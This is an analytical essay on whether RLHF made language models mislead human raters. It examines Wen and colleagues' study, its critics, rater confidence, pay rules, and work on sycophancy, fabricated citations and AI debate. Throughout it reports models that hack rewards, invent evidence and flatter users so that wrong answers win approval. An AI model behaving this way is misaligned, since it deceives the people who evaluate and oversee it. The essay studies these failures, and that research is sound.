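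Even such an increase would not mean that raters had lost insight, because more convincing errors alone would raise the share of false approvals made with certainty. The signal detection model gives a rough estimate of this effect. If training made every wrong answer look more correct by the same amount, the rise in F from 41.0% to 65.1% would correspond to a shift of about 0.62 standard deviations. The table applies that shift to a rater who is initially certain about half of her false approvals.

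| Task-specific run | Before training | After, with the same confidence per approval | After, with the same thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% | 65.1% | 65.1% |
| Wrong outputs approved with certainty | 20.5% | 32.6% | 41.7% |
| Certain share of false approvals | 50% | 50% | 64% |

On this model, a rater who kept her old thresholds would have reached 41.7%, so a result of 32.6% would mean that raters had become *more* cautious about claiming certainty. The general statement that raters made more confident errors fits both columns, and it would also fit a third column in which raters had become reckless.

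The programming result is similarly inconclusive. Most of the new false approvals came at 75% confidence, but whether raters grew less certain of each false approval depends on how often they were certain before RLHF. If they had been certain in half of their false approvals, unchanged thresholds would have led to increases of about 14 points at 100% confidence and only 4 at 75%, so the reported pattern would suggest new caution. If they had been certain in a fifth, the same thresholds would have led to increases of 8 points at 100% and 10 at 75%, which roughly matches the researchers' description without any change in the raters. The researchers' explanation, that programmers rarely think any program is free of bugs, suggests that the starting share was low.

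The chart has enough data for part of the calculation. Dividing the share of responses at 100% confidence by the combined share at 75% and 100% gives s for each model. Wen and colleagues do not report this ratio or give percentages for the separate confidence levels in their text. The answer would be imprecise in any case. With about 41 false approvals before the task-specific run and 65 after, the standard error on a change in s is around 10 points, and nearer 12 in programming, so a rise from 50% to 64% would be hard to distinguish from no change.

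A type-2 measure also requires raters' confidence in correct outputs, which the chart omits. Without it, we can't tell whether these raters' confident approvals deserved more trust than their hesitant ones, as Ines's did but Ruth's did not.

The missing ratings must exist, since raters judged about as many correct outputs as wrong ones, but outsiders may not be able to use them. The paper links to the researchers' code but does not mention releasing individual ratings. A page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Language Model Learns to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, offers the trained programming model and mentions no rater data. Anyone who has the ratings could calculate the approval-specific rates in an afternoon. Estimating a reliable M-ratio for each rater would take more data. If each program was rated once, each of the ten programmers judged about 50 programs across the two models,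 well short of the 100 trials that Rahnev recommends even for comparisons within the same people.

### What the pay rewarded

Stated confidence is easiest to interpret when raters have a reason to state it honestly. A proper scoring rule provides one. It is a payment rule under which a person maximises her expected pay by stating her true probability. The best-known example uses the squared error from the Brier score. If a rater states a confidence of q in her verdict, she earns:

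if she is right: a − b(1 − q)²

if she is wrong: a − bq²

Here a is the highest possible payment and b sets the size of the penalty. If she really has a probability p of being right, her expected pay works out as

a − b[(q − p)² + p(1 − p)]

What she says affects only the first term, which is smallest when q equals p, so she does best by being honest. Overstating her confidence hurts her exactly as much as understating it by the same amount.

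The programming raters worked under a different rule. They earned $9 for a correct verdict at 100% confidence and $4 for one at 75%. "Unsure" paid $2, as did a mistaken verdict at 75%, and a mistaken verdict at 100% paid $1. For a rater with probability p of being right, the expected payments in dollars are:

100%: 9p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 8p

75%: 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p

Unsure: 2

Claiming certainty pays more on average than claiming 75% when 1 + 8p is greater than 2 + 2p, or when p is above 1/6. A rater who picks the verdict she thinks more likely has a p of at least 1/2, so claiming certainty always has the highest average pay. Even when she has no idea and p is 1/2, it pays $5 on average, compared with $3 for claiming 75% and $2 for saying she is unsure. She never gains by answering "unsure", because claiming 75% pays at least as much whether her verdict is right or wrong.

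The next table compares this with a squared-error rule that has the same highest and lowest payments (a = 9, b = 8), for a rater who is in fact 75% likely to be right.

| Response | Study's pay if right / wrong | Expected | Squared-error pay if right / wrong | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 / $1 | $7.00 | $9 / $1 | $7.00 |
| 75% | $4 / $2 | $3.50 | $8.50 / $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Unsure | $2 / $2 | $2.00 | $7 / $7 | $7.00 |

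Under the study's rule, the rater gives up half of her expected pay by reporting her confidence honestly. Under the squared-error rule, she maximizes her expected pay by choosing the response closest to her actual confidence, p. That response is "Unsure" when p is below 0.625, "75%" when p is between 0.625 and 0.875, and "100%" when p is higher.

Wen and colleagues chose their rule because they wanted raters to look for the right answer instead of settling for the midpoint, which earns $7 under a squared-error rule. Suppose ten minutes of testing would raise a rater's p from 0.5 to 0.9. The study's rule would pay an extra $3.20 on average for that work, while the squared-error rule would pay only $1.20 more. Encouraging both honest confidence and hard work takes money, and the researchers chose to spend their fixed budget on encouraging work.

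They say the scheme is not a proper scoring rule because they wanted to discourage answers of 50%. They advise readers to interpret the confidence labels with caution and not to treat them as true probabilities.

Question answering had a simpler payment scheme, in which raters earned $3 for a correct evaluation and $1.50 for an incorrect one. As the paper describes it, their confidence did not affect the payment, so they had no financial reason to exaggerate it or to think carefully about the difference between 75% and 100%.

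### Comparing ratings under the same pay

We can't read "100%" as a probability under either scheme, so we can't use the ratings to determine whether, or by how many points, raters were overconfident. We also can't use them to measure how much more confident one group was than the other, because the two groups worked for different rewards.

Comparisons between models are safer because, within each task, the pay was the same for both models and raters didn't know which model had produced an output. If some raters always claimed certainty to earn the larger bonus, they would have done so for both. The pay may still have affected the size of the change. The programming scheme discouraged raters from answering "unsure", so some of the extra false approvals may be guesses by raters who would have answered "unsure" under a different scheme.

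The pay also can't easily explain why the two tasks had different results. It gave programmers a strong reason to claim certainty and question-answering raters none, yet the programmers' extra false approvals came mainly at 75%, and the extra certainty appeared in question answering. A programmer who chose 75% was turning down money. She may have disliked the risk of dropping to $1 or not calculated which choice would pay more, but the most likely explanation is that she had real doubts and took the label literally. Her "100%" is harder to interpret, because she could have chosen it out of conviction or to get the bonus.

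This makes the programming ratings somewhat encouraging. Many of the new false approvals came from people who recorded doubt even when it cost them money, so a developer who looked at the confidence labels would have had some warning. In question answering, a developer who trusted only fully certain approvals would have let through more wrong answers after training than before. It would make no difference to her whether the raters had become surer of each mistake or had just made more mistakes.

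## Did ordinary feedback training cause the confident errors?

Wen and colleagues describe their method as "a standard RLHF pipeline" and say that it made models misleading without anyone intending it. Chandna and colleagues disputed this in a forum post in December 2025 and later in a poster at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. They accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. But they argue that the training code left out information a developer would normally supply, and that the study is therefore weak evidence of how strong the incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

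### What the models received

In question answering, the reward model scored each argument using only the question, the two choices, and the model's answer and argument. It did not receive the passage that the question was about, so it could not distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. At best, it could learn to reward the kinds of argument that had tended to accompany right answers.

The language model also often received too little of the passage to determine the answer. Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens and the passages average about 5,000, so some cutting was unavoidable, but the code set a limit of 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues gave the full and cut passages to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked whether the cut version still contained enough to determine the answer. GPT-4o judged it insufficient for 88.6% of training questions and 86.4% of validation questions. When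 given the full passages, GPT-4o answered 95% and 92% of the questions correctly, so these figures are probably roughly correct.

When they retrained the model with the original code, it learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B on 88.5% of questions. If A and B are correct equally often, a model that always picks the same letter stays at 50% accuracy, and training can change only how well it argues.

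Chandna and colleagues say that the original paper, by Wen and colleagues, never mentions these restrictions. That is a little too strong, because an appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the passage. But the table also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, even though the code gave that model part of it, so a reader could easily have assumed the table was abbreviated.

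The programming run had milder problems. The code limited prompts to 384 tokens, which cut off the problem description in 30 to 35% of cases, and limited programs to the same length. Chandna and colleagues suspect that this encouraged dense programs that raters found hard to follow. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which left raters relying on their own tests. But Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

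The programming reward also resembled real raters fairly closely. According to Wen and colleagues, it correlated at 0.59 with raters' verdicts, while true correctness correlated at only 0.49. The correlation between one rater and another was 0.63.

### The partial rerun

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three training runs, which used question answering and the general reward model. With the original setup, reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and rewrote the prompts so that the model reasoned before choosing an answer. The new prompts also describe a checker that marks whether each quotation appears in the passage, which would make invented evidence easier to penalise.

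With all these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to about 72% during training. A further run used the same new model and prompts but, as in the original study, withheld the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the language model.

| | Passage cut or withheld | Full passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original prompts | Reward rises, accuracy slips from about 52% to 50% | Not run |
| Llama 3.1, new prompts | Accuracy barely above chance, but no fall as reward rises | Accuracy rises from 49% to about 72% |

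The right-hand column supports Chandna and colleagues' main point, since a model with the full passage learned to answer correctly. The left-hand column conflicts with their claim that the missing information entirely explains the original reward hacking (raising the reward while doing worse at the real task), because the reward hacking did not return when they removed the information again. The new model or the new prompts must also have made a difference, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. They reply that the original result is fragile either way if a newer model or a better prompt is enough to remove it. That seems fair, though it is a weaker claim than the one about missing information.

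Some evidence also suggests that the language model could learn from the restricted input, since accuracy improved when Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly. If that run used the same cut passages, the reward model's lack of information was a bigger obstacle than the language model's.

The rerun had no human raters, so it measured accuracy but not false approvals. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people in this way. However, a model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become more convincing. Suppose that errors in the corrected run had become exactly as convincing as in the original, with the false approval rate rising from 46.7% to 70.2%. Suppose also that raters were initially certain in half of their false approvals and kept the same thresholds. The signal detection model then gives these figures:

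| Per 100 answers | Before training | After the original run | After the corrected run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50 | 50 | 28 |
| False approvals | 23 | 35 | 20 |
| False approvals given with certainty | 12 | 23 | 13 |

In this example, better accuracy offsets the rise in false approvals, but raters are fully certain of about as many false approvals as they were before training. The corrected run may well have made errors less convincing, since its reward model could check arguments against the passage. Only a study with raters could show this, and nobody appears to have repeated the human evaluation. Chandna and colleagues had a small academic budget, and each training run occupied eight powerful GPUs for about three days. They did not rerun the task-specific or programming versions.

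### The original researchers' reply

Chandna and colleagues included a reply from Wen and colleagues in the forum version of their critique. Wen and colleagues call their trained models "model organisms", meaning models given a known flaw to study its effects. They say the flawed supervision was deliberate. They withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters often lack time to check a long source, and earlier debate experiments had also used judges without access to the full text. They add that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts as the largest laboratories can.

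The researchers also defend the claim that the deception was unintended. They did not prompt the models to deceive, train them on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. Their reward functions had flaws, as does any reward model built from human preferences, but they had not trained the models to go from exploiting those flaws to misleading real people.

The reply is persuasive about intention, because a developer who rewards plausible arguments without wanting false ones has not set out to produce deception. But an unusual setup can still produce an unintended result, and the paper had contrasted its "standard, innocuous practices" with earlier work that used rewards designed to be hacked. The comparison with debate experiments is also weaker than it looks. The reward model here had neither an opposing argument nor a tool that verified quotations. As Chandna and colleagues point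 out, judges in those experiments who could not read the whole text had help of this kind.

### What the dispute means for the confidence ratings

The missing passages affected training, but the raters could see the full passage when they judged the answers. Their verdicts and confidence ratings are still evidence of how people respond to those outputs, subject to the problems with pay. If the critics are right, the study is best read as a stress test of what happens when a model has learned to satisfy a judge who cannot check its claims. It could not be used to estimate how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model.

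The critique weakens the confidence results for question answering more than those for programming. The increase in errors approved with complete certainty came from question answering, where the restrictions were severe. In programming, where even the critics doubt that the restrictions explain most of the effect, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence. So the evidence that feedback training makes raters approve more errors is stronger than the evidence that it makes them approve more errors with complete certainty.

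If Wen and colleagues are right about realism, confident errors should be most common where raters reward claims they cannot check. In one example from ordinary feedback training, evaluators judged OpenAI's simulated robot hand without being able to see depth. A developer could look for the same problem in their own data by asking people with full access to the sources to recheck a sample of approvals. The recheck would measure how often raters lacked the information they needed, but not how strongly training would reinforce the resulting errors.

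### Evidence from other feedback data and training runs

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine whether feedback in general favours misleading outputs. Most measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Sycophancy differs from defending a wrong answer about a passage, where the rater may have no prior opinion for the model to echo.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined the Chatbot Arena votes that Wen and colleagues had used to train their general reward model. An automated grader scored how much each response agreed with the user's claims. The preferred response was more agreeable in 28.4% of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8%, and the rest were ties. The gap was only 8.6 percentage points, and some of it came from cases where the user was right. But on invalid moral or interpersonal claims,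 the gap was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset of judgments from five countries, people slightly preferred the less agreeable response to such claims.

Training can amplify even a small preference. Arena voters chose the more agreeable response in about 59% of comparisons that weren't ties. Under the simple model of RLHF introduced at the start, with a penalty weight τ of 0.5, a language model that initially gave agreeable responses half the time would end up giving them 67% of the time.

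Measurements of real models show less growth than this. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families at successive stages of training, using three sycophancy benchmarks. Training on preferences raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. The models were already sycophantic after fine-tuning on example answers. They learned directly from preference pairs, so reinforcement learning against a reward model could have a larger effect. The benchmarks also measure only how often a model gives way to users, so its errors could become harder to spot without changing its score.

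Fabricated sources are closer to what misled the question-answering raters. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to openly available models at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text fabricated citations at a rate of 4.8%, compared with 56.7% for models with further training. He also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, without information about whether they were real. It preferred the further-trained models' output 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. A rater who counts citations without checking them would reward the same behaviour.

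This still doesn't show that feedback caused the fabrication. The further training included fine-tuning on examples as well as training on preferences, and a model that has learned to follow instructions may invent a source because someone asked for one. Before the experiment, Naboulsi predicted that the increase would be concentrated on questions where fabrication was most tempting, but it wasn't. He concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that proof would require changing the reward during training.

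*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares models before and after RLHF more directly. After training, more than 80% of responses received an evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase. In one benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured became much more common. The increases were smaller on political questions, where weasel words rose 9.8% and unverified claims rose 4.2%. Ratings and misleading language therefore rose together, but these totals do not show whether evaluators gave the top rating to the misleading responses in particular, or how sure they were.

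### Training on users' reactions

Chandna and colleagues accept that models in commercial use have learned to mislead people, but attribute this to training on users' reactions rather than on the judgments of paid annotators. The best-known case of excessive flattery is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites it as an example of sycophancy. The withdrawal alone does not show which part of training was responsible. The disputed study also does not cleanly separate users from annotators, since Chatbot Arena's votes come from ordinary users.

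A live experiment at Meta gives clearer evidence of which responses users' reactions reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would give a response a heart. They combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a test with at least a million prompts for each version, a moderate weight on hearts raised their frequency by 9.7% and a heavier weight by 28%. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and responses became more bubbly. With too much weight on hearts, the model also learned to end conversations with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

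A heart reaction does not mean that the user judged the answer correct. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, often in conversations about companionship, recommendations or personal writing. Han and colleagues show that training can exploit people's reactions through tone, but the hearts in their data cannot be used to calculate a false approval rate and do not show how confident users were that an answer was right.

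## Do people who judge other AI outputs make the same confident errors?

Researchers other than Wen and colleagues have measured both accuracy and confidence as people judged AI answers, explanations, code or arguments. They found that people are often confidently wrong about AI outputs. Their experiments can't show whether feedback training makes this more common, because none compared a trained model with an earlier version of itself. Most used models from 2022 to 2024 that have since been replaced, so their accuracy figures are out of date, though people's reactions to fluent text may have changed less.

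### Rating a chatbot's answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o to multiple-choice exam questions or short trivia questions. Each person read the model's answers to 40 questions, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

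These estimates are graded type-1 judgments, because they concern the model's answer, not the person's own verdict. The area under the curve therefore measures how well people separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also calculated the expected calibration error by grouping the estimates into bands of probability and averaging the gap in each band between the stated probability and the share of answers that were right. They compared people's estimates with the probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers. Participants did not see those probabilities.

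| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o (small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area, people reading ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Area, model's own probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Calibration error, people | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error, model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

If the assumption of equal bell curves holds, an area of 0.59 corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.3, compared with about 1 for the models' own probabilities. Someone with a d′ of 0.3 who made full use of her impressions would have a type-2 area of only about 0.55. People like these would rarely know which of their approvals were mistaken, even with perfect self-knowledge.

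On the multiple-choice questions, the calibration error came mainly from overconfidence, which may be partly due to how the questions were chosen. The researchers chose questions to get an even spread of easy and hard cases for each model, which lowered the small GPT-4o's accuracy from 85% on a large sample of trivia to 63% on the questions people saw. Anyone who expected the model's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. But question selection cannot be the whole explanation, because PaLM 2's accuracy hardly changed (51% to 50%) and people's calibration error was largest for that model.

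In a second experiment, people judged answers more likely to be correct when the explanations were longer. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The extra words didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". A developer who trained on these ratings would therefore reward longer explanations whether or not the answers were right.

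Expressions of doubt had a more useful effect. People lowered their estimates when a model wrote that it was unsure, so the researchers kept only the ratings where a model's wording happened to match its internal probability, to simulate a model whose wording always did. The area rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, and the calibration error fell for all three models. The researchers had chosen the cut-offs between "unsure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to improve these same scores, which inflates the result. With GPT-3.5, however, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was still better than with ordinary explanations.

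On the multiple-choice questions, people also chose their own answer after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by always accepting its answer. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic were not detectably better at judging the model's answers on it.

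Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, argue that researchers should test whether any method of human oversight does better than simple deference. They ran two studies of simple oversight methods in which evaluators knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They also reanalysed data from earlier, more optimistic work and found that the evaluators had probably succeeded partly because they knew things the models did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve. A rater who knows that a model is usually correct has good reason to approve most of its outputs, but her general trust in the model doesn't help her identify the incorrect ones.

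Steyvers and colleagues suggest that RLHF may be one reason models' explanations sound surer than the models' own probabilities warrant. Raters prefer detailed explanations, so training would favour them. Another possibility is that once a model has committed to an answer, it produces whatever text best fits it. The experiments did not test either idea.

### Explanations that support the wrong answer

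In Steyvers's experiments, people had little information besides the model's explanation. Si, Goyal and colleagues compared explanations with source material in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). They asked 80 online workers to decide whether claims were true. Other people had used Wikipedia to write the claims and had made them as hard to check as possible. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them false, and rated their confidence in each verdict on a five-point scale, so these ratings are true type-2 judgments.

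The study had five groups of 16 workers. One group saw only the claims. The other four also saw, respectively, passages from Wikipedia, an explanation from GPT-3.5, both together, and two explanations arguing for opposite verdicts. The verdict in the single explanation was correct for 78% of claims.

| What workers saw | Correct verdicts where the single explanation was right | Correct verdicts where it was wrong |
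|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Workers shown a single explanation accepted it 65% of the time when it was wrong, about the same as the false approval rate Wen and colleagues measured after their task-specific training run. GPT-3.5's explanations were wrong because it had misread the passages or reasoned badly. It had not been trained to defend wrong answers about these claims. Workers often wrote that its explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages. Those shown an explanation took about a minute per claim, compared with two and a half minutes for those who read the passages, and spent about as long on right explanations as on wrong ones.

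Adding the opposing explanation removed most of this harm, but it also lowered workers' accuracy from 87% to 73% on the claims where the single explanation had been right. Workers now had to choose between two arguments instead of reading one verdict they could usually trust, and GPT-3.5 could write a plausible argument for a false claim by inventing a detail.

The confidence results are less clear. Workers who saw only the claims had appropriately low confidence. On a converted scale from 0 to 1, average confidence in the other groups was generally above 0.6 for both correct and mistaken verdicts. Si and colleagues call this overconfidence, but they did not ask workers for probabilities. A worker who was only guessing would be right half the time, and the results don't show what rating she would have given a guess. Similar confidence in correct and mistaken verdicts would suggest that workers'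 ratings did not distinguish well between them, though the researchers did not calculate a measure of this.

Workers with explanations were also less confident than those with passages, whether they were right or wrong. Explanations therefore caused the most false approvals but not the highest confidence. These averages combine claims with right and wrong explanations, so workers could still have been highly confident in their false approvals.

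### Reviewing code

Programmers can run code to check it, but they still have to judge whether their checks are right. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) studied assertions, which are lines of code that test whether a function has returned a suitable result. Each of 86 Python programmers judged whether ten assertions were correct, each shown with its function, and rated their confidence from 0 to 5. The assertions came from two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

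One function was supposed to return the elements common to two lists, without repeats. The wrong assertion looked sensible, but it kept duplicates from the first list. If that list contained the number 1 twice, the assertion rejected the function's correct result.

Programmers judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of wrong ones, so they approved about half of the wrong ones. They could tell the two apart only weakly (d′ of about 0.6) and leaned towards approval (c of about −0.3). Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both kinds.

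Programmers' equal confidence about correct and wrong assertions is only weak evidence that they had no insight into their own accuracy, because both groups of assertions received a mix of right and mistaken verdicts. Suppose that programmers were on average half a point more confident when their verdict was right. Since 74% of verdicts were right in one group and 49% in the other, average confidence would differ by only about an eighth of a point, which could easily go undetected in an experiment with 860 verdicts. Still, a developer could not have used average confidence to notice that one group of verdicts was much less reliable than the other.

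Kaufman and colleagues also varied the comments that accompanied the assertions. Comments that misdescribed the assertion raised programmers' confidence from 3.99 with no comment to 4.25, and made their verdicts less accurate than accurate comments did. Programmers therefore gained confidence from comments that gave them no detectable help, but the experiment does not show that adding a bad comment to uncommented code also lowers accuracy.

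*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on how developers review AI-written code, describes a larger experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labeled either human or AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model's wrong programs had more tangled logic. Together, these findings suggest that training could raise the false approval rate simply by making code harder to follow.

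### Judging one's own work after AI help

People can also be overconfident in work they do with AI. *Plausible Is Not Enough* cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one but were more confident that it was secure.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) found no detectable harm of this kind among learners. In the study, 704 adults practised ten fraction problems, then solved six more without help and rated their confidence in each answer. One group practised without AI. A second could ask a language model for hints or full solutions. Three more had the same assistant plus feedback on how they were using it, points for relying on it less, or both.

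The researchers measured metacognitive sensitivity by the area under the type-2 curve. It averaged 0.75 without AI, 0.70 with the assistant alone, and between 0.72 and 0.76 in the other groups, but these differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.66). Before the test, people predicted how many of the six problems they would get right. Every group beat its prediction by between half a problem and one problem, and the groups did not differ significantly.

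The experiment could have missed a moderate loss of sensitivity. Six answers are too few to measure one person's insight well, and the analysis had to exclude 303 of the 704 people because they got every answer right or every answer wrong. Calculated from the reported averages and spreads, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the group without AI and the group with the assistant alone runs from a rise of about 0.04 to a drop of about 0.14. Exposure to AI help was also light, since only 39% of the assistant-only group ever asked for a full solution. Participants were also judging their own arithmetic, not a persuasive wrong answer. The result is a reason not to assume that AI help damages self-knowledge in general, but it has little bearing on raters judging a model's arguments.

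### One adviser or two opposed debaters

The most detailed confidence data come from experiments on debate as a way to supervise AI. The experiments used questions from QuALITY, the set of long passages that Wen and colleagues also used, but the judges could not read the passage. In a consultancy, one adviser who had read it argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. In a debate, two advisers argued for opposite answers. In both formats, advisers could show the judge short quotations that the software had checked against the passage.

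In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, because a single, possibly misleading source tries to win a person's approval. They ran 413 sessions with 19 people, mostly student debaters, who took turns as judges and advisers. GPT-4 replaced the human advisers in some sessions.

| Advisers | Sessions | Judges' accuracy | Calibration error |
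|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 96 | 74% | 0.17 |
| Two people | 154 | 84% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 alone | 76 | 80% | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 against itself | 87 | 78% | 0.16 |

Debate improved judges' accuracy and calibration when the advisers were human, but made little difference to either when the adviser was GPT-4. Judges believed a consultant arguing for the wrong answer 40% of the time when the consultant was human and 13% of the time when it was GPT-4. Michael and colleagues think GPT-4's RLHF training to be helpful and honest may partly explain why it was so unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. Whether feedback training makes a model more misleading depends on what the raters reward and what they can check.

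These judges had a reason to report their confidence honestly, unlike the programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues. A judge who assigned probability p to the correct answer scored log₂(p), minus 0.05 for each extra round she requested. This is a proper scoring rule, and the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as stated confidence in it approaches 100%. The researchers ranked judges by their average score but paid them by the hour. Judges learned the correct answer after every session.

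In all four settings, judges who claimed between 90% and 100% confidence were still right less often than they claimed. In debates between people, judgments made with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time, barely above the 84% for all judgments. A judge who says 97% when she is right 88% of the time loses about 0.12 points per session compared with saying 88%, which is more than the penalty for two extra rounds of argument. Confident errors therefore occur even when the reward scheme does not encourage people to exaggerate, although a place in a ranking may be a weaker incentive than money.

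When their confidence was below 90%, judges of human debates tended to be underconfident, while judges of human consultants were overconfident even below 90%. In about half of the mistaken judgments in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer. Judges who didn't know that evidence was missing could not easily give the consultant's argument less weight.

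*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar comparison for claims about COVID-19, on which the judges already had opinions. The researchers recorded each judge's confidence before and after the session. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both times, a single AI adviser raised confidence more than a debate did (20.0% against 9.9%). Among sceptical judges who were right both times, debate raised confidence more (16.7% against 10.4%). Both results favour debate, but they come from different groups of judges, so neither confirms the other.

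In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, and made it more persuasive by having it write 16 arguments for each turn and using a preference model to choose the one most likely to win over a judge. With these advisers, 21 human judges were right 78% of the time in consultancies and 88% in debates. They were also better calibrated in debates. At every minimum confidence level the researchers set, the remaining judgments were more accurate in debates than in consultancies. This would be useful to a developer who keeps only confident labels, but it does not show that debate makes people better at recognizing their errors, because higher overall accuracy could produce the same pattern.

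The same paper comes closest in this literature to a before-and-after comparison. Khan and colleagues increased the number of arguments the preference model chose from and measured the effect on judges that were themselves language models. The preference model scored arguments without access to the passage, as the reward model did in the question-answering runs by Wen and colleagues, so the selection favored arguments that sounded right to someone who could not check them. In consultancies, advisers defending wrong answers gained more from the selection than advisers defending right ones, and the judges' accuracy fell. In debates, advisers defending right answers gained more, and accuracy rose.

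Selecting among finished arguments is milder than training because it leaves the model unchanged, but it still made a lone adviser more misleading. Khan and colleagues tested people only with the most persuasive advisers, so the experiment does not show whether people's confidence would have risen or fallen as their accuracy declined.

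## Why can confidence rise while accuracy falls?

Psychologists have found many questions on which people are more confident in the wrong answer than in the right one. Their experiments use trivia, word lists and simple pictures, so any conclusion about people who rate AI outputs is an inference. But the results suggest how a model could make raters both less accurate and more confident, even if the raters judge their own verdicts the same way as before.

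### Confidence as agreement among considerations

In *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (2012), Koriat compares a person answering a question to a statistician drawing a sample. To choose between two possible answers, the person brings a few considerations to mind, such as a fact, an image or a sense that one name sounds familiar. Each consideration favours one answer, and she chooses the answer that most of them favour. Her confidence depends on how large that majority is.

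In the simplest version of Koriat's model, a person draws about seven considerations, and each counts equally. People asked to list their reasons gave about three per question, but Koriat assumes that many considerations are hard to put into words. He measures consistency as 1 − √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of considerations that favour the chosen answer. Consistency is 0.5 when the considerations are evenly split and 1 when they all agree.

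People sense the balance of reasons for and against an answer from cues such as how long they took and how much conflict they felt, rather than by counting them, so their confidence may not depend on the content of those reasons. In one of Koriat's earlier experiments, people who had to list four reasons for their answer were less confident in it than people who listed only one, presumably because the later reasons were harder to find.

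One explanation is that confidence mainly reflects how likely a person is to give the same answer again, whether or not it is right. This fits a small study in which people judged pairs of AI responses again after three days and repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones.

The model also predicts that confidence will differ between people who give different answers to the same question. Koriat assumes that people with similar experience draw on much the same pool of considerations. Suppose that 70% of the pool favours answer A and each person draws seven considerations. About 87% of people will choose A. The rest draw an unusual sample and choose B, but their samples are rarely one-sided. At least six of the seven considerations favour A in 33% of samples and favour B in only 0.4%. People who choose A should therefore be more confident on average, even if A is wrong.

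Koriat tested this by asking 41 people 105 general-knowledge questions. Average confidence was 70.9% in majority answers and 64.6% in minority answers. On the questions with the most agreement, the gap was about 20 percentage points. The pattern was very similar in the more and less knowledgeable halves of the group.

### Questions that most people get wrong

Koriat came to the idea through a 1970s study in which he asked people to guess the meanings of words in languages they didn't know, such as which of "tuun" and "luk" meant "deep" and which meant "shallow". They were right 54% of the time when they called their answer a wild guess and 66% when they thought it reasonably likely to be right, but it was unclear how they could tell which guesses were good. In a follow-up he included word pairs that most people match wrongly, and on those pairs people were more confident in their wrong guesses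 than in their right ones. People had been more confident in the answers that most others also chose, and in the first study those answers were usually right.

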